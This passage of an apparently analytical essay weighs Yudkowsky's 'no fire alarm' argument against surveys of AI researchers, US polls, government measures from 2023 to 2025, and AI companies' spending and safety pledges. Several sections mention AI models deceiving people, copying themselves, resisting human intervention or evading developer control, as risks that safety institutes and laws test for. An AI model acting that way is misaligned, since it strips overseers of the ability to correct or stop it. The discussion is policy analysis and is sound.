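Yudkowsky had taken the 2016 gap as a sign that researchers had no model and were giving answers that sounded respectable. But each person answered only one of the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Thinking about particular occupations first may have affected the answers, but there are other possible explanations. Grace and colleagues suggest that people may have pictured physical work only when they thought about jobs, or may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines instead of when the machines would be good enough. Also, only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without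 a major disruption.

A second wording effect is harder to explain away. Half of the researchers named the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of success. The others gave the chance of success within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023 the first group's answers put the even chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Reversing the question therefore changed the forecast by more than a year of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had. (Each survey gave both versions equal weight, so this does not explain the 13-year shift.)

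Together, the two effects show that most researchers had no settled model of when AI would reach human level. They do not show that researchers had no model of anything, or that they were trying to sound respectable, since a researcher who wanted to discourage hype would presumably have given a late date under any wording. The forecasts also responded to events, although unevenly. For 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average between 2022 and 2023, and for 11 of them it moved later. Most of those tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move.

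Respondents asked about jobs also named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and the most common category was "Computer and Mathematical". This result fits Yudkowsky's argument that researchers judge AI by how hard their own work feels.

### How likely researchers thought extinction was

The typical researcher did not become more worried in 2023. The median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome (the question's example was human extinction) stayed at 5 percent. The mean fell, and the share of researchers who put the chance at 10 percent or more dropped from 48 to 38 percent. Mean estimates changed little on questions that asked only about human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. They were about 16 percent in both years for AI advances in general, and about 20 percent for a failure to control AI.

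The last two figures are inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control is one form of extinction from AI and so can't be the more likely of the two. Different people answered the two questions, so the mismatch is another sign that the numbers are rough. But however AI Impacts asked the question, about half of the researchers gave extinction-level outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

The share of surveyed AI researchers who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority grew, but nearly all of that rise came between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT. The signatories of 2023 were therefore voicing a concern that was already common in their field, which is what Hendrycks, who organised the extinction statement, said he was trying to reveal. The surveys don't prove that researchers had been afraid to speak, since a person can think a 5 percent risk is real and still have little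 interest in discussing it.

The researchers also disagreed about a remedy. When asked in 2023 what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 percent chose a slower pace, some form of which had been proposed in the pause letter. Another 38 percent chose a faster pace, and 27 percent chose the current one.

Worried researchers might have been more likely to reply. Grace defends her own survey against this objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, noting that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress and that 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave extinction a median chance of 5 percent. These respondents are unlikely to have replied because of an interest in the subject,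 but it is hard to know how much their estimates mean when they had barely considered the question.

### Researchers' unprompted worries

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked AI researchers in June and July 2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. Three percent named existential risk, and another 4 percent named the difficulty of aligning or controlling AI. The most common answer was deliberate malicious use, at 11 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. About 5 percent were most worried about hype.

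O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts surveys for treating researchers as forecasters and for asking directly about extinction. They conclude from their own survey that researchers mostly regard AI as a normal technology. Grace replies that this survey had a much lower response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who opened the questionnaire. They analysed 4,260 responses from 99,516 invitations, or about 4 percent.

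The two results are compatible, since somebody can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. But the difference matters for the fire alarm argument, because common knowledge depends on what people say and do in front of one another, and a person who names a 5 percent risk when a questionnaire asks for one may not mention it to colleagues. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. This further supports claim 1, at least among researchers.

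### What Americans told pollsters

On 3 April 2023, less than a week after the pause letter was published, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned. Respondents had just read a question about the pause letter that quoted its phrase "profound risks to society and humanity", which may have raised these figures. In a follow-up that month, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people than AI did.

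When YouGov repeated the question in November, after the extinction statement and months of news coverage, 18 percent were very concerned and 25 percent somewhat concerned. Together they made up 43 percent, down from 46 percent in the earlier poll. The statement did not produce a lasting rise in public concern about extinction.

Support for a pause was high but depended on the wording. In April, YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, then asked about a six-month pause, which 69 percent supported and 13 percent opposed. Later that month Rethink Priorities, a research group, polled 2,444 adults after telling them that some technology leaders had signed and others disagreed. It estimated 51 percent support and 25 percent opposition. A later poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, asked about a "legally enforced pause" on advanced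 AI research. According to AI Impacts, 49 percent supported it and 25 percent opposed it. Supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one or more in each poll, so the direction of opinion is more reliable than the exact figures.

People were also more willing to say that an AI catastrophe was possible than that it was likely. In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by Reason, 61 percent of 4,415 adults said AI could threaten the future of civilization. Rethink Priorities estimated that only 9 percent of people thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, and 22 percent within fifty. When it asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 42 percent chose nuclear war and 4 percent chose AI. In their daily lives, about 72 percent worried little or not at all about AI.

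Few people seem to have thought of AI unprompted. Every month Gallup (2024) asks Americans an open-ended question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Between September 2023 and June 2024, 30 to 38 percent named an economic problem. In March 2024 immigration was the most common single answer, at 28 percent, according to Semafor's *What Americans are worrying about* (2024). AI was not among the leading answers. Someone can care about AI and still think inflation is more urgent, so this is a demanding test, but politicians have more reason to act on problems that voters raise themselves.

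*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to communicate the risks of AI, also finds little strong evidence that the prominent warnings increased public interest in regulating AI. One of its explanations is that people avoid reminders of death. If so, a warning about extinction could put people off thinking about the subject even if they agreed with the warning in a poll and weren't afraid of looking foolish.

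### What people think other people believe

None of these answers tests claim 2, that it will never be common knowledge that people can act on the danger without looking foolish. People don't risk looking foolish when they answer an anonymous questionnaire, so their answers can reveal worry they might otherwise hide, but not whether they feel free to show it. Testing the claim requires knowing what people think others believe.

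Researchers have measured pluralistic ignorance about climate change. In a worldwide poll, 89 percent of people wanted their governments to do more, and other studies consistently find that people underestimate how many others share their concern.

For AI, the most direct measurement comes from a Rethink Priorities poll in April 2023, in which respondents guessed what share of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. The average guess was 18 percent and the median 13 percent, while 9 percent said they believed it themselves. Pluralistic ignorance, in which a worried majority thinks it is a minority, would produce guesses that were too low, so the poll gives no sign of it. Rethink Priorities suggests that some respondents may have concealed their own belief and revealed it through their guess about others, or may simply have guessed too high.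 The poll surveyed the general public only once, and extinction within ten years is an extreme belief. Many more people might worry about a longer period and misjudge how many others do.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 671 researchers answered a question about how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher on when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Only 10 percent said "a lot", and 44 percent said "not much". The actual forecasts were decades apart, so some researchers may have thought the field agreed more than it did. But the answers don't show whether they thought their colleagues expected an earlier or later date.

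The other question was how much people's concerns about future risks from AI came from misunderstanding AI research. Fifty-five percent answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". They may have been thinking of the general public, but a worried researcher could reasonably expect some colleagues to think that researchers' concerns came from misunderstanding too. This result modestly supports claim 2, and it dates from after the extinction statement.

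Nobody appears to have asked AI researchers all three questions needed to settle the matter: what they believe, what they think their colleagues believe, and how they think those colleagues would regard someone who called AGI imminent and changed their work because of it. Answers to the third would give an estimate of *q*, the chance of looking foolish in the waiting-room example. Asking in 2022 and again in 2024 would have shown whether the 2023 warnings had lowered *q*.

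## 2023 to 2025: what governments did, and what they undid

Only the conduct of institutions, not opinion polls, can test Yudkowsky's sixth claim, that institutions which failed to respond early will not respond competently later. In 2023, the American and British governments issued many statements about advanced AI but imposed few obligations. By the end of 2025, the main binding rules on catastrophic risk from AI came from the European Union and two American states.

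### The Senate hearing

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before he signed the extinction statement, Sam Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee. According to the official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (U.S. Senate, 2024), he suggested licences and safety tests for AI models above some threshold of ability, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for global rules. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the pause letter, wanted a cabinet-level organisation for AI, although he thought AGI might be fifty years away. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI. Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies pleading with senators to regulate them, though Fortune noted that technology leaders had also cautioned against heavy-handed rules.

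The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted an old remark by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal said Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare", and asked what Altman's was. Altman talked about jobs, and Marcus then told the senators that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had still not said what was. Altman replied that the industry might cause "significant harm to the world" and that the technology could go "quite wrong".

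Altman had published the original remark in 2015. In his answer, he may have been tactful, or careful about what he said under oath as the head of a company. The answer fits the Center for AI Safety's complaint that people found it hard to talk about the most severe risks. It also shows how easily a listener could reinterpret a warning about extinction as one about unemployment.

Senator Josh Hawley said the hearing could not have happened a year earlier, because the technology had not yet reached the public. Congress held more hearings but did not pass a licensing law.

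### Voluntary promises

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (White House, 2023), the companies agreed to have staff and outsiders check new models for dangerous abilities, including helping to make biological weapons or copying themselves. They also agreed to protect unreleased models from theft and help people recognise AI-generated pictures and sound.

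The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market. The pause letter had asked companies to stop at nearly the same threshold, but the White House asked them to test their models and continue. The promises carried no penalties and were to last until regulations on much the same issues came into force.

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, had started its own talks at a summit in Hiroshima in May. On 30 October its leaders published the result, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which lists eleven voluntary actions for anyone who develops advanced AI. Under the code, developers should consider whether a model might copy itself or train other models, and whether one event could start a chain reaction that harms an entire city. Neither document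 mentions extinction or AI escaping human control, although a model that copies itself would have an obvious way to escape human control.

### Biden's executive order

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on the same day. Part of it had legal force because it relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence. Companies developing the most powerful models had to tell the government about their training runs, their protections for the finished models, and the results of their safety tests.

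Until the Commerce Department chose a better threshold, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, roughly five times outside estimates for GPT-4. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ calculations a second also had to report them. Running perfectly, such a cluster would reach the model threshold in

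10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds,

or about 11.6 days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so training would take longer, but the two thresholds together made it hard to build a covered model without the government knowing.

The order's definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade "human control or oversight" through deception. Its rules for such models did not mention extinction, and they allowed a company to train any model as long as the company reported it. Most of the order instructed government agencies, and the AI policy database AGORA, in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, classes it as applying mainly to government.

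The Associated Press reported that Biden had grown more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI. Yudkowsky had imagined a Hollywood film setting off a badly reasoned general panic. Biden's worry differs from that scenario because it was one person's, and he had also been meeting AI scientists.

### Bletchley Park and the two institutes

The clearest link between the warnings and a government's actions is a speech by the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on 26 October 2023. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he quoted the extinction statement in full and argued that leaders have a responsibility to act when the biggest developers of a technology warn about it themselves. He then said that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk, that some experts thought it would never happen, and that he did not want to be alarmist. Britain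 would not "rush to regulate", he said, partly because he did not see how to write sensible laws for something nobody fully understood.

A prime minister could discuss human extinction in a formal speech, which is some evidence against claim 2, that acting on the danger would never become socially safe. But he also denied being alarmist, which suggests that alarm was still embarrassing.

The following week Sunak hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, had reported that he wanted other countries to accept the words "catastrophic harm". He largely succeeded. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".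 They named "unintended issues of control" as a possible source of risk but did not mention extinction. They agreed to study the risks together and meet again, but accepted no duties.

On the second day, ten of these countries, the EU and several leading AI companies backed a statement about cooperating on safety tests, *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023). China was not among them. The summit also commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI, led by Yoshua Bengio.

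Britain's most lasting contribution was the AI Safety Institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK government, 2023) described its job as testing advanced models, including for whether they could deceive people, copy themselves or resist human intervention. The institute grew out of a taskforce with an initial £100 million. The government planned to fund it at the taskforce's 2024–25 level every year until 2030, if it could show that it still needed the money. But the institute was "not a regulator", had no say over whether a company released a model, and depended on companies to let it test their models.

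The British government wrote in a paper that it hoped the institute's tests would act as an "early warning system". It also acknowledged that people were learning to build powerful AI faster than they were learning to make it safe. Katja Grace had proposed a similar alarm, but with a response agreed in advance. Britain set up its tests without deciding what anyone would do if they revealed a danger.

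During the summit, the United States announced its own AI Safety Institute within the federal standards agency. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2024, less than a tenth of what Britain had initially provided. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test new models before release, but it could not require them or any other company to do so.

### Seoul and Sacramento, 2024

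At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish their own safety rules. Each would name in advance the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model it could not keep below that level. The promise included a planned response, which Britain's early warning system lacked, but each company chose its own threshold and no government could enforce the promise.

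California's legislature tried to put something similar into law with SB 1047, a bill covering models that used more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued those who did not. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio supported it.

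Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of where people used them, and said that small specialised models might be just as dangerous. Anyone worried about losing control of AI would still start with the most capable models, which are usually the largest, although computing power is a crude measure of danger. Newsom agreed with the bill's author that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and asked a group of experts for advice.

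### Repeal, Paris and two new names

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (note in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). The duty to report had lasted less than fifteen months. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make the reports regular but never completed it. Three days later, Trump ordered officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and to write a new plan for AI (Federal Register, 2025).

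The third summit, which France called the AI Action Summit, took place in Paris in February 2025. About sixty governments endorsed its closing statement, including China and India, but the United States and Britain declined. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. British officials gave nearly the opposite reason, complaining that the statement was vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The statement contained little about catastrophic risk, so refusing to sign it was not in itself a retreat from the Bletchley declaration. The summit's shift away from catastrophic risk was a clearer sign that governments' attention had moved elsewhere.

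Days later Britain renamed its organisation the AI Security Institute. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that tracks AI policy, says this added cyberattacks and other hostile uses of AI to the institute's original work on testing advanced models. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* still lists research on loss of control among the work it funds. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models but had not introduced them by the end of 2025.

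The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. But the centre kept testing models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The administration's AI plan, published in July, gave it more of this testing and called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems.

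### State laws

Newsom's experts reported in June 2025, and on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto, he signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The causes it lists include a model that evades its developer's control.

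The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation. Most of the duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so one fine is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for them. The requirement to publish a plan probably matters more, because outsiders can compare the plan with what the company does.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. Meanwhile, federal politicians were trying to stop such laws. The House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

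### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, long before ChatGPT. The proposal covered uses of AI, with the strictest duties for "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Governments were discussing rules for general-purpose models by 2022. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament, including the two leading its work on the Act, published a response to the pause letter. They thought parts of the letter were alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention, and they promised rules for it.

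The final Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of Biden's threshold, the law presumes the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, but did not let the Commission fine these developers until August 2026.

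The Act's preamble mentions problems of control and models that copy themselves. An official code of practice, which Bengio helped write, requires developers who sign it to assess four risks, including loss of control. The code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to comply with the Act.

In July 2026 the EU postponed the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 and August 2027 to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The delay applied to uses such as hiring and lending, not to the duties for general-purpose models. Critics of the 2023 warnings had feared that talk of extinction would distract governments from harm that AI was already doing, and in Europe the rules for everyday harm did arrive later. But supporters of the delay mainly argued that technical standards were not ready and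 that the rules would burden European companies.

### What the warnings caused

ChatGPT prompted both the warnings and much of the official interest in AI, so governments might have done many of the same things even if nobody had signed a warning. In her foreword to the paper on the institute, Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, called ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment" and did not mention the open letters.

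Much of the work also had earlier origins. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a copy of the White House's announcement, lists a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", efforts against biased algorithms and $140 million for research institutes. These dealt with discrimination, privacy and American science, and would have made sense even if nobody had warned of extinction.

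| Measure | Under way before the pause letter? | Did its makers cite the warnings? | Did it bind any company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | No, though related work on bias was | Not in the text | No |
| G7 code | No | Not in the text | No |
| Biden's executive order | No | Not in its rules for powerful models | Yes, to report, until January 2025 |
| Bletchley declaration | No | Yes, Sunak did as host | No |
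| UK institute | No, but it began as a project to build up British AI | Yes, Sunak did when he announced it | No |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes, in draft | Yes, leading legislators did | Yes, from August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | No | Indirectly, through SB 1047 | Yes, from January 2026 |

Britain's AI taskforce is an example of how the warnings could change a policy without creating it. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, a press release from April 2023, presented the taskforce mainly as a way to speed up Britain's own AI capability, though it did promise "safe" AI. In June the government chose Ian Hogarth to lead it. Hogarth, an investor, had written in the Financial Times that spring that companies should slow down the race to "God-like AI". By November the research team had become a safety institute that tested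 for loss of control. ChatGPT alone would not obviously have led officials to test for this, since its users saw invented facts and fluent homework, not a machine escaping human control. The appearance of that danger in official documents is therefore probably the warnings' most distinctive effect.

The warnings had much less effect on what governments forced companies to do. In the same week as the pause letter, Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI take ChatGPT offline in Italy for about a month. It acted under an existing privacy law because of how OpenAI handled personal data. China's rules for public chatbots, in force from August 2023, were also binding, but they mostly concerned content and security. No government in this period stopped a company from training a model because people might lose control of it, and none adopted the pause the letter requested.

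### A real response, or continued failure?

One argument that governments made a real response is that some of their measures survived. Britain's institute outlasted the government that founded it, and the OECD credits it as the model for others in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. Even an administration hostile to the language of safety kept the American institute's testers under another name. Bengio's report, commissioned at Bletchley, came out in January 2025. The declaration that mentioned loss of control imposed no duties, but California now requires large developers to plan for that risk. Grace's model predicts roughly this pattern of small steps, in which early documents make later ones easier to write.

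Yudkowsky's law of continued failure describes how governments responded well. In 2023 they said that the harm might be catastrophic and that safety was falling behind, but they then mostly asked companies to act voluntarily. By the end of 2025, none of the AI safety institutes could keep a dangerous model off the market. The only federal duty on American developers ended after an election, and California's governor vetoed the state's first attempt at a stricter law.

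The repeal is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's law than it looks. Voters elected a president who had promised to revoke the order, and he did, which is a different kind of failure from ignoring a danger that everyone accepts. Biden's order was also easy to undo because Congress had never passed a law to replace it. But the slow growth of European and Californian rules contradicts only a strong version of Yudkowsky's law, in which failing institutions never improve. He claimed that they would not become competent, and rules with small fines and no power to require permission before training do not refute that.

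Fear of a rival helped turn Roosevelt's hesitant start on uranium into an enormous programme. In 2025 American officials also feared a rival, China, but they used the race as a reason to remove rules on AI developers.

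## 2023 to 2025: what AI companies did after the warnings

No leading laboratory agreed to the six-month pause, which would have lasted until late September 2023. It is hard to establish which of them trained a model larger than GPT-4 in that time, because companies rarely announce when a training run starts or how big it is.

### The six months after the letter

In May 2023, Google was probably training a model with more computing power than OpenAI had used for GPT-4. At its annual conference that month, Google (2023) described Gemini, its next large model, as "still in training". Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI models, estimates that Google used about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations to train the largest version, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. These estimates are rough, and Google did not say in May which version it was training.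 Epoch AI inferred the Gemini figure partly from the model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

OpenAI had the most powerful model, and Altman denied that it was training a bigger one. In April he told an audience at MIT that an earlier version of the letter had wrongly claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he said (SiliconANGLE, 2023). In May he told the Senate under oath that the company had no plans to start within six months. OpenAI may therefore have kept to the letter's terms without agreeing to them, and nothing Altman said suggests that the letter changed the company's plans.

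The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* reports that Altman also complained that OpenAI was doing other things "on top of GPT-4" that raised safety issues the letter left out. His complaint was fair, because a limit on the size of training runs does not cover what engineers add to a finished model. OpenAI later built "reasoning" models, such as o1, that do much more computing while working out an answer.

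Anthropic was raising money for the kind of system that the letter's signatories wanted to postpone. Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* quotes a TechCrunch report from April 2023 on a document Anthropic prepared for investors. The company planned to build a model "10 times more capable" than the most powerful AI of the day, and expected to need a billion dollars over the next 18 months.

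Elon Musk, probably the most famous person to sign the letter, registered a company called X.AI in Nevada in March 2023, the month the letter came out. In April he said he would launch a rival to Google's and Microsoft's chatbots. Sriram, Mehta and colleagues (2023) reported that by July his team included engineers who had worked at DeepMind, Google and Microsoft.

### Computing power and money

Epoch AI counts the models that took at least 10²⁵ calculations to train. That threshold is about half its estimate for GPT-4, so the count includes models of roughly GPT-4's scale and larger. Using Epoch AI's data, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counted none at the end of 2022, 4 at the end of 2023, 24 at the end of 2024 and about 30 by April 2025. Epoch AI's own list stops in mid-2025 with 33 models. Fourteen have estimates above GPT-4's, although one of these was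 still in training.

According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations was Grok-3, which Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Biden's executive order had required companies to report training runs above that size, but Trump had revoked it a month earlier. By this estimate, no company released a model that large while the order was in force.

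Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ calculations, about 22 times as many as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 23 months earlier. Training computation therefore grew about fivefold per year between the two models, the same rate that Epoch AI gives for leading language models since 2020. If the letter slowed the growth of training runs at all, the effect is too small to see in these figures.

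Spending also rose. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent just over $200 billion on data centres, equipment and other long-lived assets in 2024 and about $410 billion in 2025, according to Goldman's *Big Tech will spend nearly $700 billion on AI this year* (2026). Estimates differ depending on what analysts count. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) gives Bloomberg's lower figure of $359 billion for 2025 and notes that the same companies spent $31 billion a decade earlier. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, a specialist's annual review, adds equipment that the companies finance through leases, for a total of $416 billion.

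Not all of this money went into AI. About $38 billion of Amazon's share in 2025 fell outside its cloud business, much of it for shops, warehouses and trucks. Silicon Canals cites an estimate that about three quarters of the spending planned for 2026 would pay for AI infrastructure. Even so, spending in 2025 and planned spending for 2026 total about $1.1 trillion, which fits Paul Christiano's side of the 2021 takeoff debate. He expected investment in AI to reach trillions of dollars, which was nearly impossible under Yudkowsky's model.

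Some companies cut back for a while. Meta and Amazon's cloud business both spent less in 2023 than in 2022, and Microsoft slowed its building of data centres in late 2024 and gave up some leases. Meta was redirecting its spending towards AI at the time of its slowdown, and Microsoft was renegotiating its partnership with OpenAI. Neither slowdown appears to have been related to the warnings.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the extinction statement, and his company's spending grew faster than that of the largest technology companies. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

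### Safety policies and the superalignment team

The companies also made new promises about safety. Anthropic adopted a scaling policy in 2023, and OpenAI (with its Preparedness Framework) and Google DeepMind wrote their own policies.

In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to stop at a level of risk that each would choose for itself. On paper, this is a conditional pause, but the first company to reach its limit would have to stop while rivals with looser limits carried on.

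OpenAI made a more measurable promise, pledging 20 percent of its computing power to a "superalignment" team that would work out how people could keep control of AI much more capable than themselves. It dissolved the team in May 2024, about a year after Altman signed the extinction statement. The research may have continued on other teams, but the decision shows how easily a company can undo a voluntary arrangement.

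OpenAI could have kept the pledge without losing its position among AI companies. The computing power used in training runs was growing fivefold a year, so a company that trained its models on only 80 percent of its computing power would fall about seven weeks behind (ln 1.25 ÷ ln 5 = 0.14 years). That delay is much shorter than the six months the pause letter had asked for, or the six months that OpenAI, by Altman's account, waited between training GPT-4 and releasing it.

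Governments tested some models before release, but with much less money than the companies had. Britain initially gave its AI taskforce £100 million. In 2025 the four big technology companies together spent that much in less than three hours, on average. Some gap is to be expected, because testing a model costs far less than building a data centre.

### Why people who signed kept racing

People in the smoke-filled room may stay seated because they are afraid of looking foolish, and the pause letter was partly an attempt to remove that fear. In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Max Tegmark, who helped lead the effort, said that many people had been anxious about AI but afraid of being "branded Luddite scaremongers". He wanted them to feel safe discussing whether to slow down, and had never expected an immediate pause. In another interview that autumn,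 reposted in AIPressRoom's *Six months on from the "pause" letter*, he said he had found this anxiety among the heads of technology companies as well as researchers.

Tegmark thought the letter had succeeded. The Senate held hearings, and politicians suddenly felt comfortable asking about the danger. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei then signed a warning about the risk of extinction, so fear of ridicule is unlikely to be why their companies kept training larger models.

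Competition is a better explanation. A company that stops alone is still exposed to whatever its rivals build, and it falls behind quickly, because the leading training runs grow fivefold a year, more than doubling in size every six months.

An invented example shows why a company might continue even if its head sincerely fears the result. Five companies are developing advanced AI, and each one that continues adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. The head of each company counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 and a place in the race as a gain of 50. Every company that continues therefore costs everybody 20 in expected losses (0.02 × 1,000). The result for any one company depends on what the other four do:

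| | Other four continue | Other four stop |
|---|---|---|
| This company continues | 50 − 100 = −50 | 50 − 20 = 30 |
| This company stops | −80 | 0 |

Each company does better by 30 if it continues, whatever the others do. Yet if all five continue, each ends up with −50, compared with 0 if they all stop. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The heads of all five companies could honestly sign a statement that the race is too dangerous and still continue it.

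Now suppose that stopping also makes a company look foolish, which lowers both figures in the bottom row by 10. A fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense, a public signal that it is acceptable to act, would remove the embarrassment and restore the table as shown, but every company would still continue because of competition. A rule that penalized every company that continued, including rivals, by more than 30 would make stopping the better choice in both columns.

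New evidence of danger could change the result without a penalty. If the heads came to believe that each company added 6 percentage points to the risk instead of 2, a company that continued would lose 60 and gain 50, so each would stop even if the others didn't. In Yudkowsky's terms, such evidence would be smoke rather than a fire alarm, because it would change the heads' beliefs about the danger itself.

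The example assumes that a company lowers the total risk by stopping, and some company heads think the opposite. Fortune (2023) reported Musk as saying that AGI seemed likely to happen anyway, so he could "either be a spectator or a participant", and that a spectator could do little to influence the outcome. He also did not want one company to dominate AI. Altman had written that February that both an out-of-control superintelligence and an autocratic government with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do grievous harm to the world. Someone who believes that a more careless or more hostile group would take their place has a reason to continue, and neither an alarm nor an appeal to conscience would remove it. The belief is also convenient for anyone who wants to build AI, and if every company acts on it, the race has more competitors.

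Companies may also have continued because their leaders thought the danger was small or the profits were large. Silicon Canals reports that Sundar Pichai, the head of Alphabet, said the risk of investing too little was "dramatically greater" than that of investing too much. He was talking about business risk, which would have given him the same reason to spend even if AI posed no danger.

One way to tell leaders who feel trapped from those who are simply unworried is to see whether they support rules that would bind everyone. Altman supported such rules in 2023, when he proposed licences to the Senate. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing shows that he thought a threshold of computing power would be easiest, if officials could move it as algorithms improved, but he preferred a test of what a model could do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents.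 In May 2025, however, at a hearing about beating China, he stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI down, according to Fortune (2025). Both positions make sense for someone worried about rivals, because an American licence would bind Google but not a company in Beijing. Both also fit ordinary commercial interest, so his testimony doesn't show which motive mattered more.

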